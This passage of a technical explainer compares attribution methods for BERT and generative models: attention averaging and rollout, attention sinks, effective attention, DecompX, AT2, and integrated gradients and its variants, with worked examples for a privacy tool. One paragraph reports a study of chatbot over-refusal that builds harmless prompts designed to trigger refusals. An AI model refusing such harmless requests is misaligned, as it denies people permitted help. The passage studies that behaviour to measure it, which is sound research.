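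The order of the steps also affects the scores. Deleting SEP's row and column first, rescaling each of the two remaining rows to sum to 1, and then averaging the columns gives scores of 0.71 and 0.29.

The average gives each head a weight of 1/144, whatever that head does. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens and found that its heads behaved very differently. Four heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one. Such attention adds almost nothing to a ranking, because nearly every token has one neighbor on each side and so receives about the same amount. Other heads were more specialized. One in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, and one in layer 5 found a correct earlier mention of the same person or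 thing 65% of the time.

### The CLS row and the last layer

A BERT classifier uses only the final CLS vector, so only the CLS row of each matrix in the last layer affects the prediction. Column means from that layer therefore consist almost entirely of irrelevant weights. This is a good argument for using the CLS row if the target output is a class probability. It doesn't apply if the target depends on all the final vectors, as it does in the 2026 budget experiments by Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes.

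However, the CLS row of the last layer may not distinguish much between words. Clark and colleagues measured its entropy before fine-tuning at 3.89 nats, which is as spread out as equal attention to about 49 tokens. A classifier trained for a specific task could be more selective. Using only the last layer also leaves out the eleven earlier layers, in which CLS has already collected information from the words.

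### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back through all the layers. Because each layer adds its heads' output to the vectors it received, rollout mixes the layer's averaged attention matrix W in equal parts with the identity matrix I, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

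It then multiplies the matrices, starting from the first layer:

Ã₁ = A₁, and Ãₗ = AₗÃₗ₋₁ for each later layer l.

Each entry of the result adds up all the paths from a position in the top layer back to an input token, and each path counts as the product of its weights. Suppose two layers both have the attention matrix from the example. The rows of A are then (0.6, 0.05, 0.35), (0.15, 0.55, 0.3) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The amount that "terrible" receives from "tremor" over both layers is

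0.6 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.075.

The first row of the product is (0.385, 0.075, 0.54). If we take column means of the product and drop SEP, "terrible" gets 0.58 and "tremor" 0.42, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 under plain averaging.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. They also tested attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow between CLS and each input token. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the attention scores in the CLS row with these changes and with gradients. The table gives the average rank correlations.

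| Score | Replacement, layer 1 | Replacement, last layer | Gradients, last layer | Gradients, last layer of DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

In the last layer of the small model, rollout was far better than raw attention at predicting the effect of replacing a word. But raw attention in the first layer did nearly as well, without multiplying any matrices. Rollout's first-layer figure is also oddly low, since at that point rollout has only halved the weights in the CLS row and added 0.5 to the weight CLS gives itself, which can't change the order of the words. So the fall from 0.69 to 0.32 seems to come from the rank of a single special token.

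Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT on 100 film-review sentences and found that all three correlations with gradients were close to zero. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) says that they used no benchmark that defines relevance independently of BERT, and that raw attention was the only other relevance method they compared with rollout. The 2020 paper's own method uses gradients to produce different scores for different classes. Rollout can't do this, because the attention matrices are the same for every class.

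### Separators and punctuation

The 0.7 for SEP in the example is plausible. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the SEP tokens. Most of their segments had two of these among 128 tokens, so the pair would have received about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. Heads in early layers often attended to CLS, and heads in the deepest layers often attended to full stops and commas. Dropping the special tokens leaves the punctuation in, so a full stop can rank above every word in a list based on the last layers.

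Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to SEP when its function doesn't apply to the current word. Each word's attention weights have to sum to 1, so the head can't give every token a weight of zero. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words that are not nouns mostly attend to SEP. SEP might also receive so much attention because it gathers information about the whole segment for other positions to use. In that case SEP should attend broadly to the segment, but more than 90% of its attention went to SEP tokens.

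To test this, they computed the gradient of BERT's loss on masked words with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to SEP becomes high, the gradients for attention to SEP were very small, so slightly changing this attention would hardly affect BERT's output. Gradients describe the effect of small changes only, so this does not prove that BERT could do without SEP.

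Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how so much attention can have so little effect. The output of a head at position i is

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after multiplication by the head's part of the output matrix. A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.35, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. They therefore scored tokens by the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖.

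On almost the same Wikipedia data, SEP, CLS and punctuation contributed little by this measure. For SEP, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that gave it more weight tended to have shorter vectors for it. The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Vector length varied by about 22% around a head's average, which is enough to change the order of words with similar weights but rarely of words with very different weights.

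The measure also favours rare words. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. Favouring rare words could help a privacy tool, since rare details tend to identify people more precisely. But a list of word frequencies can identify rare words without a language model, and BERT's tokenizer may split a rare surname into several common word pieces.

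### Attention sinks in generative models

An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention despite having little meaning. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count BERT's SEP and CLS tokens as sinks in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, but most recent work concerns the first token in generative models. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention of any token in 98% of heads. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model goes to the marker at the beginning of the text in a typical prompt.

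The explanation is similar to the one for BERT. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a large attention weight on that token adds little to the output. The first token's key vectors are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which keeps the attention scores high. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker, which has the shortest value vector.

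They argue that this arrangement is useful because it limits how much the layers mix tokens together. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the change spread much further through Gemma's vectors if they had removed the beginning marker. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token starts low and jumps around layer 2, just as the length of that token's hidden state increases sharply.

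Some researchers don't consider sinks inert. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, cites an analysis for the claim that the sink contains global information that affects the output. In a strict decoder, though, the first position can attend only to itself, so the beginning marker must contain the same information for every text and can't contain any about the particular patient or document.

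A tool that uses attention from a generative model can drop the beginning marker, as it would drop SEP, but the first token can become a sink even if it is an ordinary word. If the tokenizer adds no marker, "Marta" might get the highest score in "Marta Kowalczyk from Røros has a terrible tremor" because it comes first. The result would look sensible, since the tool would protect a name, but if the sentence began "The patient Marta Kowalczyk", the top score might go to "The".

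### Tokens mix across layers

After the first layer, the vector at "tremor" also contains information from other tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT-base on 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset. For each hidden vector, they computed gradients with respect to all the input tokens and expressed each token's gradient size as a share of the total. The token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

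In the first three layers, a position's own token always contributed more to it than any other token did. By the sixth layer this was no longer true for 18% of tokens, and in the last two layers it was untrue for 30%. Brunner and colleagues therefore criticized summing the attention to a position over layers, since the position may contain a different mixture of tokens in each layer. Plain averaging has this problem because it adds up column j as if it always referred to word j.

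Despite the mixing, Brunner and colleagues could still recover 93% of the input tokens from the last layer with a learned linear transformation. Most of the mixing comes from nearby words, so attention to "Kowalczyk" in a late layer may partly be attention to "Marta" or "Røros". This does little harm if all three need protection, but more when a private word stands among ordinary ones, as "tremor" does after "terrible".

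### Different weights, same output

Even within a single layer, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. The 2019 dispute over simple classifiers had already raised this possibility, and Brunner and colleagues proved it for transformers. They wrote the output of a head as AT, where A is the n × n attention matrix and row j of T is the vector f(xⱼ) from Kobayashi and colleagues' formula. T has n rows, but its rank can't exceed the head dimension, which is 64 in BERT-base. If n is greater than 64, some combination of rows with coefficients ã adds up to zero:

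ãT = 0, with ã ≠ 0.

Adding ã to a row of A changes the weights but not the output. The new weights must also sum to 1, and this extra condition means the argument needs a text of at least 66 tokens. A typical medical report is long enough, but the eight-word example sentence is not. No weight may be negative either. Because the softmax makes every original weight strictly positive, adding a small enough multiple of ã keeps them all positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output, and the range of alternatives grows with the length of the text.

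Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that does not affect the output by subtracting from each row its component in the directions ã. They called the result effective attention. For texts of up to 64 tokens it normally equals the raw weights, and for longer texts its correlation with them falls as length increases. The peak at SEP in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with the evidence from gradients and vector lengths. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1.

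The proof shows that nobody can recover the weights from the output, but not that BERT could have computed the alternatives, since a head calculates its weights from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that Brunner and colleagues largely ignored a constraint imposed by the size of the key vectors. The table of scores before the softmax also has limited rank, so a head can't produce every set of weights. The paper proposes modified encoders whose weights are easier to identify, with no loss of accuracy on text classification.

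Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, replied that attention can still explain predictions once its irrelevant part is removed. Their efficient attention removes only the directions that change neither the output nor the sum of the row, so each row still sums to 1. For a given T, any two sets of weights with the same output have the same efficient attention. They also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which would make it a probability distribution, unlike effective attention.

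The last claim is false. Take three tokens with T values of 0, 1 and 2, and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The only direction that changes neither the output nor the sum is (1, −2, 1). Removing the component in that direction gives 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These still sum to 1 and produce an output of 0.03, but one is negative. The second token's score has risen from 0.01 to 0.33 because the projection returns the smallest vector of weights with the same output and sum, rather than the weights the model used.

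Naim and Asher tested classifiers with a single attention layer, following Wiegreffe and Pinter's design, rather than BERT. Replacing the raw weights with efficient attention hardly changed the predictions, as it mathematically must. Their figures cast doubt on their claim that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient attention as the original weights. By one of their distance measures, the two versions of efficient attention were 0.15 to 0.70 apart on the four datasets, while the predictions were only 0.01 to 0.17 apart. Their theorem covers weights that give the same attention output from the same hidden states, and two models can make the same prediction without meeting either condition.

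Naim and Asher show that non-uniqueness alone is a weak argument against raw attention as a word score, because the output fixes some of what the weights contain. They do not show that raw attention is a reliable word score. For a privacy tool, mixing across layers seems a more serious problem than non-uniqueness, since it affects short texts too.

### Tracking vectors through the whole model

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure covers one head at a time, and rollout combines layers but reduces every vector to a single number. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps the vectors. It splits the vector at each position into one part per input token and passes each part through every layer separately, so that the parts always add up to BERT's actual vector.

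Splitting a vector into parts from each input token is straightforward where the model only adds vectors or multiplies them by fixed matrices. The feed-forward network contains a nonlinear function, which DecompX replaces with a straight line through the origin and the point that BERT computed. Finally, DecompX passes the parts of the CLS vector through the classifier to get each token's positive or negative contribution to each class. The contributions to a class sum to the model's score for that class.

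The DecompX paper tested the scores on fine-tuned BERT-base by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how much the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over different shares of masked tokens. The table compares DecompX with integrated gradients and with GlobEnc and ALTI, two methods that apply rollout to vector-based scores. Higher numbers are better.

| Method | SST-2 (sentiment) | MNLI (inference) | QNLI (question answering) | HateXplain (hate speech) |
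|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX won by a wide margin, and leaving out the classifier hurt its performance more than leaving out the feed-forward networks. But the comparison put the other methods at a disadvantage. Modarressi and colleagues computed integrated gradients with a coarse step size of 0.1 and scored each token by the length of its gradient vector. That score can't distinguish words that support the predicted class from words that oppose it, and masking an opposing word raises that class's probability. GlobEnc and ALTI have the same limitation. DecompX treats the attention weights as fixed, so its scores leave out a word's effect on where other positions attend.

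### Learning a coefficient for each head

The method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested on generative models, with a learned coefficient for each head, is called Attribution with Attention (AT2). For each head h in layer l, it computes the attention that the generated text gives to a piece of the input s, then combines the results as

score(s) = Σ θₗₕ · attentionₗₕ(s).

Plain averaging is the special case where all the coefficients θ are equal, and training starts there. In each random removal, the researchers hid each input token with probability 1/2 and measured the probability of the model's original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients over 1,000 steps to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the logits of the measured probabilities.

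Any improvement over plain averaging therefore comes from the choice of heads. AT2 consistently beat the average. The useful heads were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek reasoning model, so a rule such as "use the middle layers" would not work for every model. The coefficients transferred between tasks, and training them on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training them on the task itself.

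Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by using them to choose which passages to keep when a model answered questions from several documents, most of them irrelevant. Over 4,000 questions, keeping the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the answers more than keeping the top passages from plain averaging.

The same may not hold for BERT, which was not tested, but learning its 144 coefficients in the same way would take little compute. The scores would still be additive, so they would miss interactions between words, like the one in "not terrible". Attention also reflects all of a model's candidate outputs. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to the evidence for both, so the scores for "cat" will give weight to words that matter only for "dog".

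## Computing integrated gradients for a BERT classifier

Unlike attention weights, integrated gradients (IG) explains a single target output and covers all the computation between the word embeddings and that output. Its scores still depend on the developer's choice of target, empty input, and method for combining each token's 768 values into one. The example here is a BERT-base classifier fine-tuned to label texts as positive or negative, with the input "Marta Kowalczyk from Røros has a terrible tremor".

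### Saturated outputs

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG because the plain gradient fails when an output has levelled off. They illustrate this with a function of one variable,

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. F rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient score would give x no credit, although F would be 0 if x were 0.

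IG instead averages the gradient from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in F.

In the earlier example, "terrible" alone raises the classifier's z from 0 to 5. The gradient at the real input is nearly zero, but IG attributes 0.993 − 0.5 = 0.493 to the word.

### The formula and a proof of completeness

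For a target output F, an input x and a reference input x′, the score of the i-th input number is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference input to the real one. The integral is the average gradient along that line.

For F = x₁x₂, with the reference input (0, 0) and the input (1, 2), the points on the line between them are (α, 2α), where α runs from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂ = 2α, which averages 1, and x₁ changes by 1, so its score is 1. The gradient for x₂ is x₁ = α, which averages 0.5, and x₂ changes by 2, so its score is also 1. The scores sum to 2, which is the change in F between the two inputs. Multiplying each input by its gradient at (1, 2) would instead give scores of 2 and 2, which sum to 4, twice the change in F.

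The property that the scores always sum to F(x) − F(x′) is called completeness. To prove it, treat F along the line as a function of α alone. By the chain rule,

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IG scores. The proof requires F to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of BERT.

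### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that researchers can't easily tell a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model by experiment, so they listed properties that a good method should have:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the reference differ in one number and the outputs differ, that number gets a nonzero score.
- Sensitivity (b): a number that F does not depend on gets a score of zero.
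- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Completeness: the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: if F is a weighted sum of two models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry preservation: two inputs that F treats interchangeably get equal scores if their values are equal in both the input and the reference.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity (a), as the ReLU example shows. Completeness implies sensitivity (a), because when only one number changes, it has to account for the whole change in output. Attention weights fail implementation invariance, because different attention weights can produce the same output. Sensitivity (b) guarantees a score of zero only for numbers that never affect the output for any text, so "Kowalczyk" may get a nonzero score even if swapping the surname leaves this prediction unchanged.

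Many paths lead from a reference to an input, and different paths can give different scores. In the example with F = x₁x₂, moving x₁ first and then x₂ gives scores of 0 and 2. Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which states that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then proved that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry.

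Averaging over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives x₁ the whole score of 1 because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line. A method that averages over the orders in which the inputs can be changed gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly notes that later uniqueness proofs support IG, but each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also don't specify which target output or reference input to use.

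### From a sentence to a table of scores

For the sentiment classifier, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the target output F.
2. Choose the layer whose vectors count as the input, usually the embeddings.
3. Choose a reference input and check what the classifier outputs for it.
4. Run the classifier on m evenly spaced points between the reference and the real embeddings, and compute the gradient of F at each point.
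5. Average the m gradients, then multiply each number by the corresponding xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Check that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), and increase m if they are too far off.
7. Reduce the 768 scores of each token to one.

With 15 tokens, the fifth step produces 11,520 scores. Fifty interpolation steps require 50 forward and backward passes through BERT, whereas attention weights come from a single forward pass.

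A two-class classifier computes a logit for each class, and the softmax turns the two logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, so one logit can rise without its class becoming more probable. The difference between the logits is therefore a better target for integrated gradients than either logit alone.

Integrated gradients can rank words differently depending on whether the target is the logit difference or the probability. The rankings would be identical if the logit difference were a linear function of the embeddings, but BERT is not linear, and the probability gives more weight to the part of the path where the prediction is still uncertain. Suppose the logit difference starts at 0, and "tremor" raises it by 4 in the first half of the path and "terrible" by 6 in the second half. "Terrible" ranks first if the target is the logit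 difference, but "tremor" ranks first if it is the probability, which rises from 0.5 to 0.982 in the first half and by only 0.018 in the second.

Integrated gradients can be computed on BERT's word embeddings or on their sums with the position and segment vectors. Both give the same result if the reference is another token at the same position, because the position and segment vectors cancel in x − x′. The choice matters if the reference is zeros, because setting the sums to zero also removes the word order, so some of the score reflects position.

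The reference can also either keep or replace the special tokens, CLS and SEP. For a translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues set all embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers. A token that is the same in the reference and the input has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its score is zero. Keeping the special tokens therefore means that the words account for the whole change in output. If the reference replaces CLS and SEP, they receive part of the total, and dropping their scores afterwards breaks completeness.

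### Zeros, padding or masks

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a reference input that contains no signal and gives a score near zero. For images, they used a black picture. For text, they recommended all-zero embeddings, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, but they acknowledged that this input is not a valid text. Their evidence for text came from a convolutional question classifier and an LSTM translator, a year before BERT appeared.

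A two-class classifier cannot give both classes a probability near zero, because the probabilities sum to 1. The closest equivalent is a reference input for which the model assigns similar probabilities to both classes. If the example sentence has a 0.93 probability of being negative and the reference has 0.55, the token attributions must sum to the difference, 0.38. If the reference also had 0.93, the attributions would sum to 0, and positive and negative attributions would cancel even though the model was confident.

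The two usual alternatives to a baseline of zeros are the padding token (PAD), which fills up short texts in a batch, and the mask token (MASK) from BERT's pretraining. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for MASK because BERT learned to use it in place of any word, whereas PAD's embedding is untrained and could lie close to some words and far from others.

Enguehard compared PAD and MASK as reference inputs on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, using three sets of film reviews. One of the measures was comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest scores. The comprehensiveness of IG was 0.11 to 0.35 higher with MASK than with PAD in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Enguehard also reports changes in log-probability, but these are harder to compare because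 they differ between the two sets of results even for gradient times input, which has no reference input. Something else about the log-probability test may therefore have changed.

But MASK is absent from fine-tuning, so the classifier's output for a sentence made entirely of masks may not be neutral.

### The number of steps

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m.

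For F = x₁x₂ in the earlier example, each input's approximate score with m steps is 1 + 1/m. The total is 2.2 with 10 steps, 2.04 with 50 and 2.02 with 100, so the completeness error falls from 10% to 2% to 1%. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step would give exactly 2 here, because the gradients grow linearly along the path.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) reports errors for DistilBERT on SST-2 of 8.1% with 10 steps, 3.4% with 30, 1.2% with 100 and 0.7% with 300.

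Using more steps made little difference to which words ranked highest. Sanyal and Ren masked the top 20% of words and measured the change in the log-probability of the predicted class. The change was −0.984 with 10 steps and −0.940 with 300, where a lower number means the masked words were more influential. When Enguehard increased the steps from 50 to 250 for BERT on the same dataset, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

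A small completeness error shows that the sum approximates the integral well in total, but errors in individual scores can still cancel out. The completeness error can also be just as small with a badly chosen reference as with a good one. Checking whether IG finds the right tokens requires other tests, such as adding a clue to the text whose effect is known.

### One score from 768 numbers

A token's score is usually the sum of its 768 numbers. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, point out that this preserves completeness, because adding numbers in groups does not change their total. The sum also keeps its sign, so words that support the prediction get positive scores and words that oppose it get negative ones.

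Some developers instead use the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The next table uses invented scores and two-dimensional embeddings to show how this choice can change the ranking.

| Token | Scores by dimension | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| "Marta" | 0.6, −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.85 |
| "has" | −0.2, −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.22 |
| **Total** | | 0.2 | 1.43 |

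The sum ranks "terrible" first, while the norm ranks "Marta" first. The two dimensions of "Marta" push the output in opposite directions, so they cancel out in the sum, but the norm squares them and makes the effect look large. The norms total 1.43, although the output changed by only 0.2. The norm also hides that "has" opposes the prediction.

Another defect of the norm is that it depends on the axes of the embedding space. Suppose a token's embedding differs from the reference by (1, 1) and its average gradient is (1, −1). Multiplying these dimension by dimension gives scores of 1 and −1, which have a norm of 1.41. Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns the difference into (1.41, 0) and the gradient into (0, −1.41), so both scores and the norm become 0. Yet a model that used the rotated embeddings and undid the rotation in its first layer would give the same output as the original model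 for every text. The sum of the scores is 0 in both cases, because it is the dot product of the difference and the gradient, which rotation does not affect.

A privacy tool that uses norms might therefore protect "Marta" in this example and seem to work well, even though the word had no net effect on the output. If only the size of a word's influence matters, the tool can sum the attributions across dimensions and then take the absolute value. This still gives up completeness, but it doesn't count dimensions that cancel out as influence. Both methods give one score per token, so the scores for the pieces of a name like "Kowalczyk" still have to be combined.

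### Points between words

BERT was trained only on inputs built from its 30,000 token embeddings. The point halfway between the embeddings of "terrible" and PAD almost certainly matches none of them. Every point on the path, except the real sentence and any reference made of real tokens, is therefore a kind of input that BERT never saw in training. Its gradients at those points may be a poor guide to how it processes language.

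Sanyal and Ren's discretized integrated gradients (DIG) bends the path so that it passes close to real words. For each word, the algorithm searches for an anchor among its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then adjusts the anchor so that each coordinate lies between those of the word and the reference. Suppose the word is at (1, 1), the reference at (0, 0) and the anchor at (0.8, 1.2). The anchor's first coordinate is already between 0 and 1, so it stays the same. The second is not, so with 10 steps the algorithm changes it to 0.9, a tenth of the way from the word to the reference. The next point on the path is therefore (0.8, 0.9), and the search continues from the anchor.

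Sanyal and Ren proposed two ways to choose the anchor. The first picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and the second picks the neighbour with the most dimensions already in range. For BERT on SST-2, the average distance from the points on the path to the nearest real word was 0.302 with IG, 0.249 with the first method and 0.173 with the second. With PAD as the reference, DIG outperformed IG and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

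It is less clear that closeness to real words caused the improvement. For RoBERTa on IMDb, smaller distances went with worse results. When Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, the log-probability measure for DistilBERT on IMDb improved from −0.446 to −0.834, close to the −0.878 of their best version. People who ranked highlighted sentences preferred DIG to IG, but their rankings measure whether the explanations are plausible. Adding more steps lengthens DIG's path, and its completeness error rose from 2.3% with 10 steps to 11.0% with 300. Inserting extra points between the existing ones reduced the error.

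Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution describe a 2024 successor, Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, which also follows a curved path near real words. The notes report that it outperformed IG on sentiment and question answering.

Enguehard raised a different objection to both IG and DIG. They move all the words at once, so the sentences along the path can have no clear meaning or a very different one. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) moves only one word along each path. The path for "terrible" runs from the real sentence with "terrible" masked to the real sentence, and the method repeats this for each word.

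The table gives the comprehensiveness of the three methods for BERT, with PAD and with MASK as the reference.

| Dataset | IG, PAD | DIG, PAD | SIG, PAD | IG, MASK | DIG, MASK | SIG, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| IMDb | 0.117 | 0.192 | 0.352 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.201 | 0.267 | 0.360 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 |

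DIG beat IG with a PAD baseline but lost to it with a MASK baseline, as it also did on DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Switching the baseline from PAD to MASK therefore improved plain IG more than replacing its straight path with DIG's nonlinear one. SIG had the highest comprehensiveness in every row of the table, and with MASK it beat IG in seven of nine comparisons across the three models.

Completeness holds for each word's own path in SIG. If F(x) is the output for the sentence, then the sum of word i's scores over the dimensions is

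F(x) − F(x with word i masked).

The right side is the effect of masking the word, so SIG's word scores are leave-one-out scores. Enguehard divides them all by a common factor, which does not change their order. A tool that needs only word scores can therefore skip the gradients and run the classifier once on the full sentence and once for each masked word. Computing SIG for 2,000 IMDb reviews with BERT took Enguehard around five days on a single graphics card. SIG's good results in a test that removes words are also expected, because its scores measure the effect of removing each word.

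Because SIG uses a separate path for each word, the word scores no longer have to sum to the total change. In the example with F = x₁x₂, x₁ gets a score of F(1, 2) − F(0, 2) = 2 and x₂ also gets 2, for a total of 4 instead of 2.

The opposite error occurs when two words are redundant. Let F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with an input of (1, 1) and a reference of zeros. Either word alone brings the output to 1, so removing one doesn't change the output, and SIG gives both a score of 0. IG gives each 0.5. In a review with several equally negative words, or a medical note that mentions a diagnosis twice, SIG can miss words that together determine the output.

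### Scores from inside the model

Newer variants apply IG to the vectors inside BERT. Mersha and Kalita's context-aware layer-wise integrated gradients, from February 2026, computes IG at every layer with 50 steps, using the layer's hidden states as the input and zeros as the reference, and sums over the dimensions. It then multiplies the token scores by the gradients of the class score with respect to the attention weights, averages over the heads, and combines the layers by multiplying matrices, as attention rollout does. For BERT-base, this takes about 12 × 50 = 600 forward and backward passes per text.

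On film reviews in which people had marked the words that justified the label, the new method's top tokens overlapped with the marked words more than the top tokens of IG, rollout and several other methods did, which is evidence of plausibility. Mersha and Kalita tested the effect of removing high-scoring parts of the input only on images, where the new method did better than IG. Inserting the most important patches first gave an average confidence of 0.617, compared with 0.473 for IG, and deleting them first gave 0.215, compared with 0.346 (lower is better for deletion). They describe the results as more faithful for all their tasks, but they did not measure faithfulness for text. The method's scores satisfy completeness only approximately, because it rescales and multiplies them.

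*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies IG within a single layer to measure how much each token contributes to the output of each attention head, and how much each head contributes to the layer's final vector. Because these outputs are vectors, the target is the L2 norm of the output's change from its reference value. The method still sums over the input dimensions, so using the norm this way preserves completeness for the chosen target.

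Suzuki and colleagues tested whether multiplying the two sets of contributions gave the same result as applying IG to the whole layer, using BERT-base, 32 steps and 1,700 sentences. The reference for the attention step made the most difference. Switching between the two best references for the feed-forward step changed the distance between the results by at most about 0.001. The test measured how consistent the decomposition is, but they did not test whether the contributions predict the effect of changing a word.

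*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides a predicted token's probability among the layers of a generative model. It applies the model's final output step to the hidden states of successive layers and integrates along the line from each state to the next. By the same theorem that proves completeness, each integral equals the difference between the probabilities at its two ends, so completeness is exact for any number of steps and the calculation needs no gradients. Nguyen confirmed this on a small Llama model, but had only planned to test whether disabling the layers with high scores lowers the probability most. Because the method scores layers, it can't rank the words of an input.

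Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a simpler adjustment in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*. They trained a DeBERTa classifier, a relative of BERT, to predict which prompts a chatbot would refuse. They then computed IG for the classifier's output probability and divided each token's score by the token's frequency in English, to rank common words lower. They put the top three tokens into new, harmless prompts designed to trigger a refusal.

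Pu and colleagues did not test whether the adjusted scores find better triggers than plain IG. In a privacy tool, the adjustment would tend to favour names. If "terrible" is 100 times as frequent as "Kowalczyk", the surname ranks higher as long as its IG score is more than a hundredth of the score for "terrible". Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths favour rare words in the same way.

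## Combining the scores of word pieces

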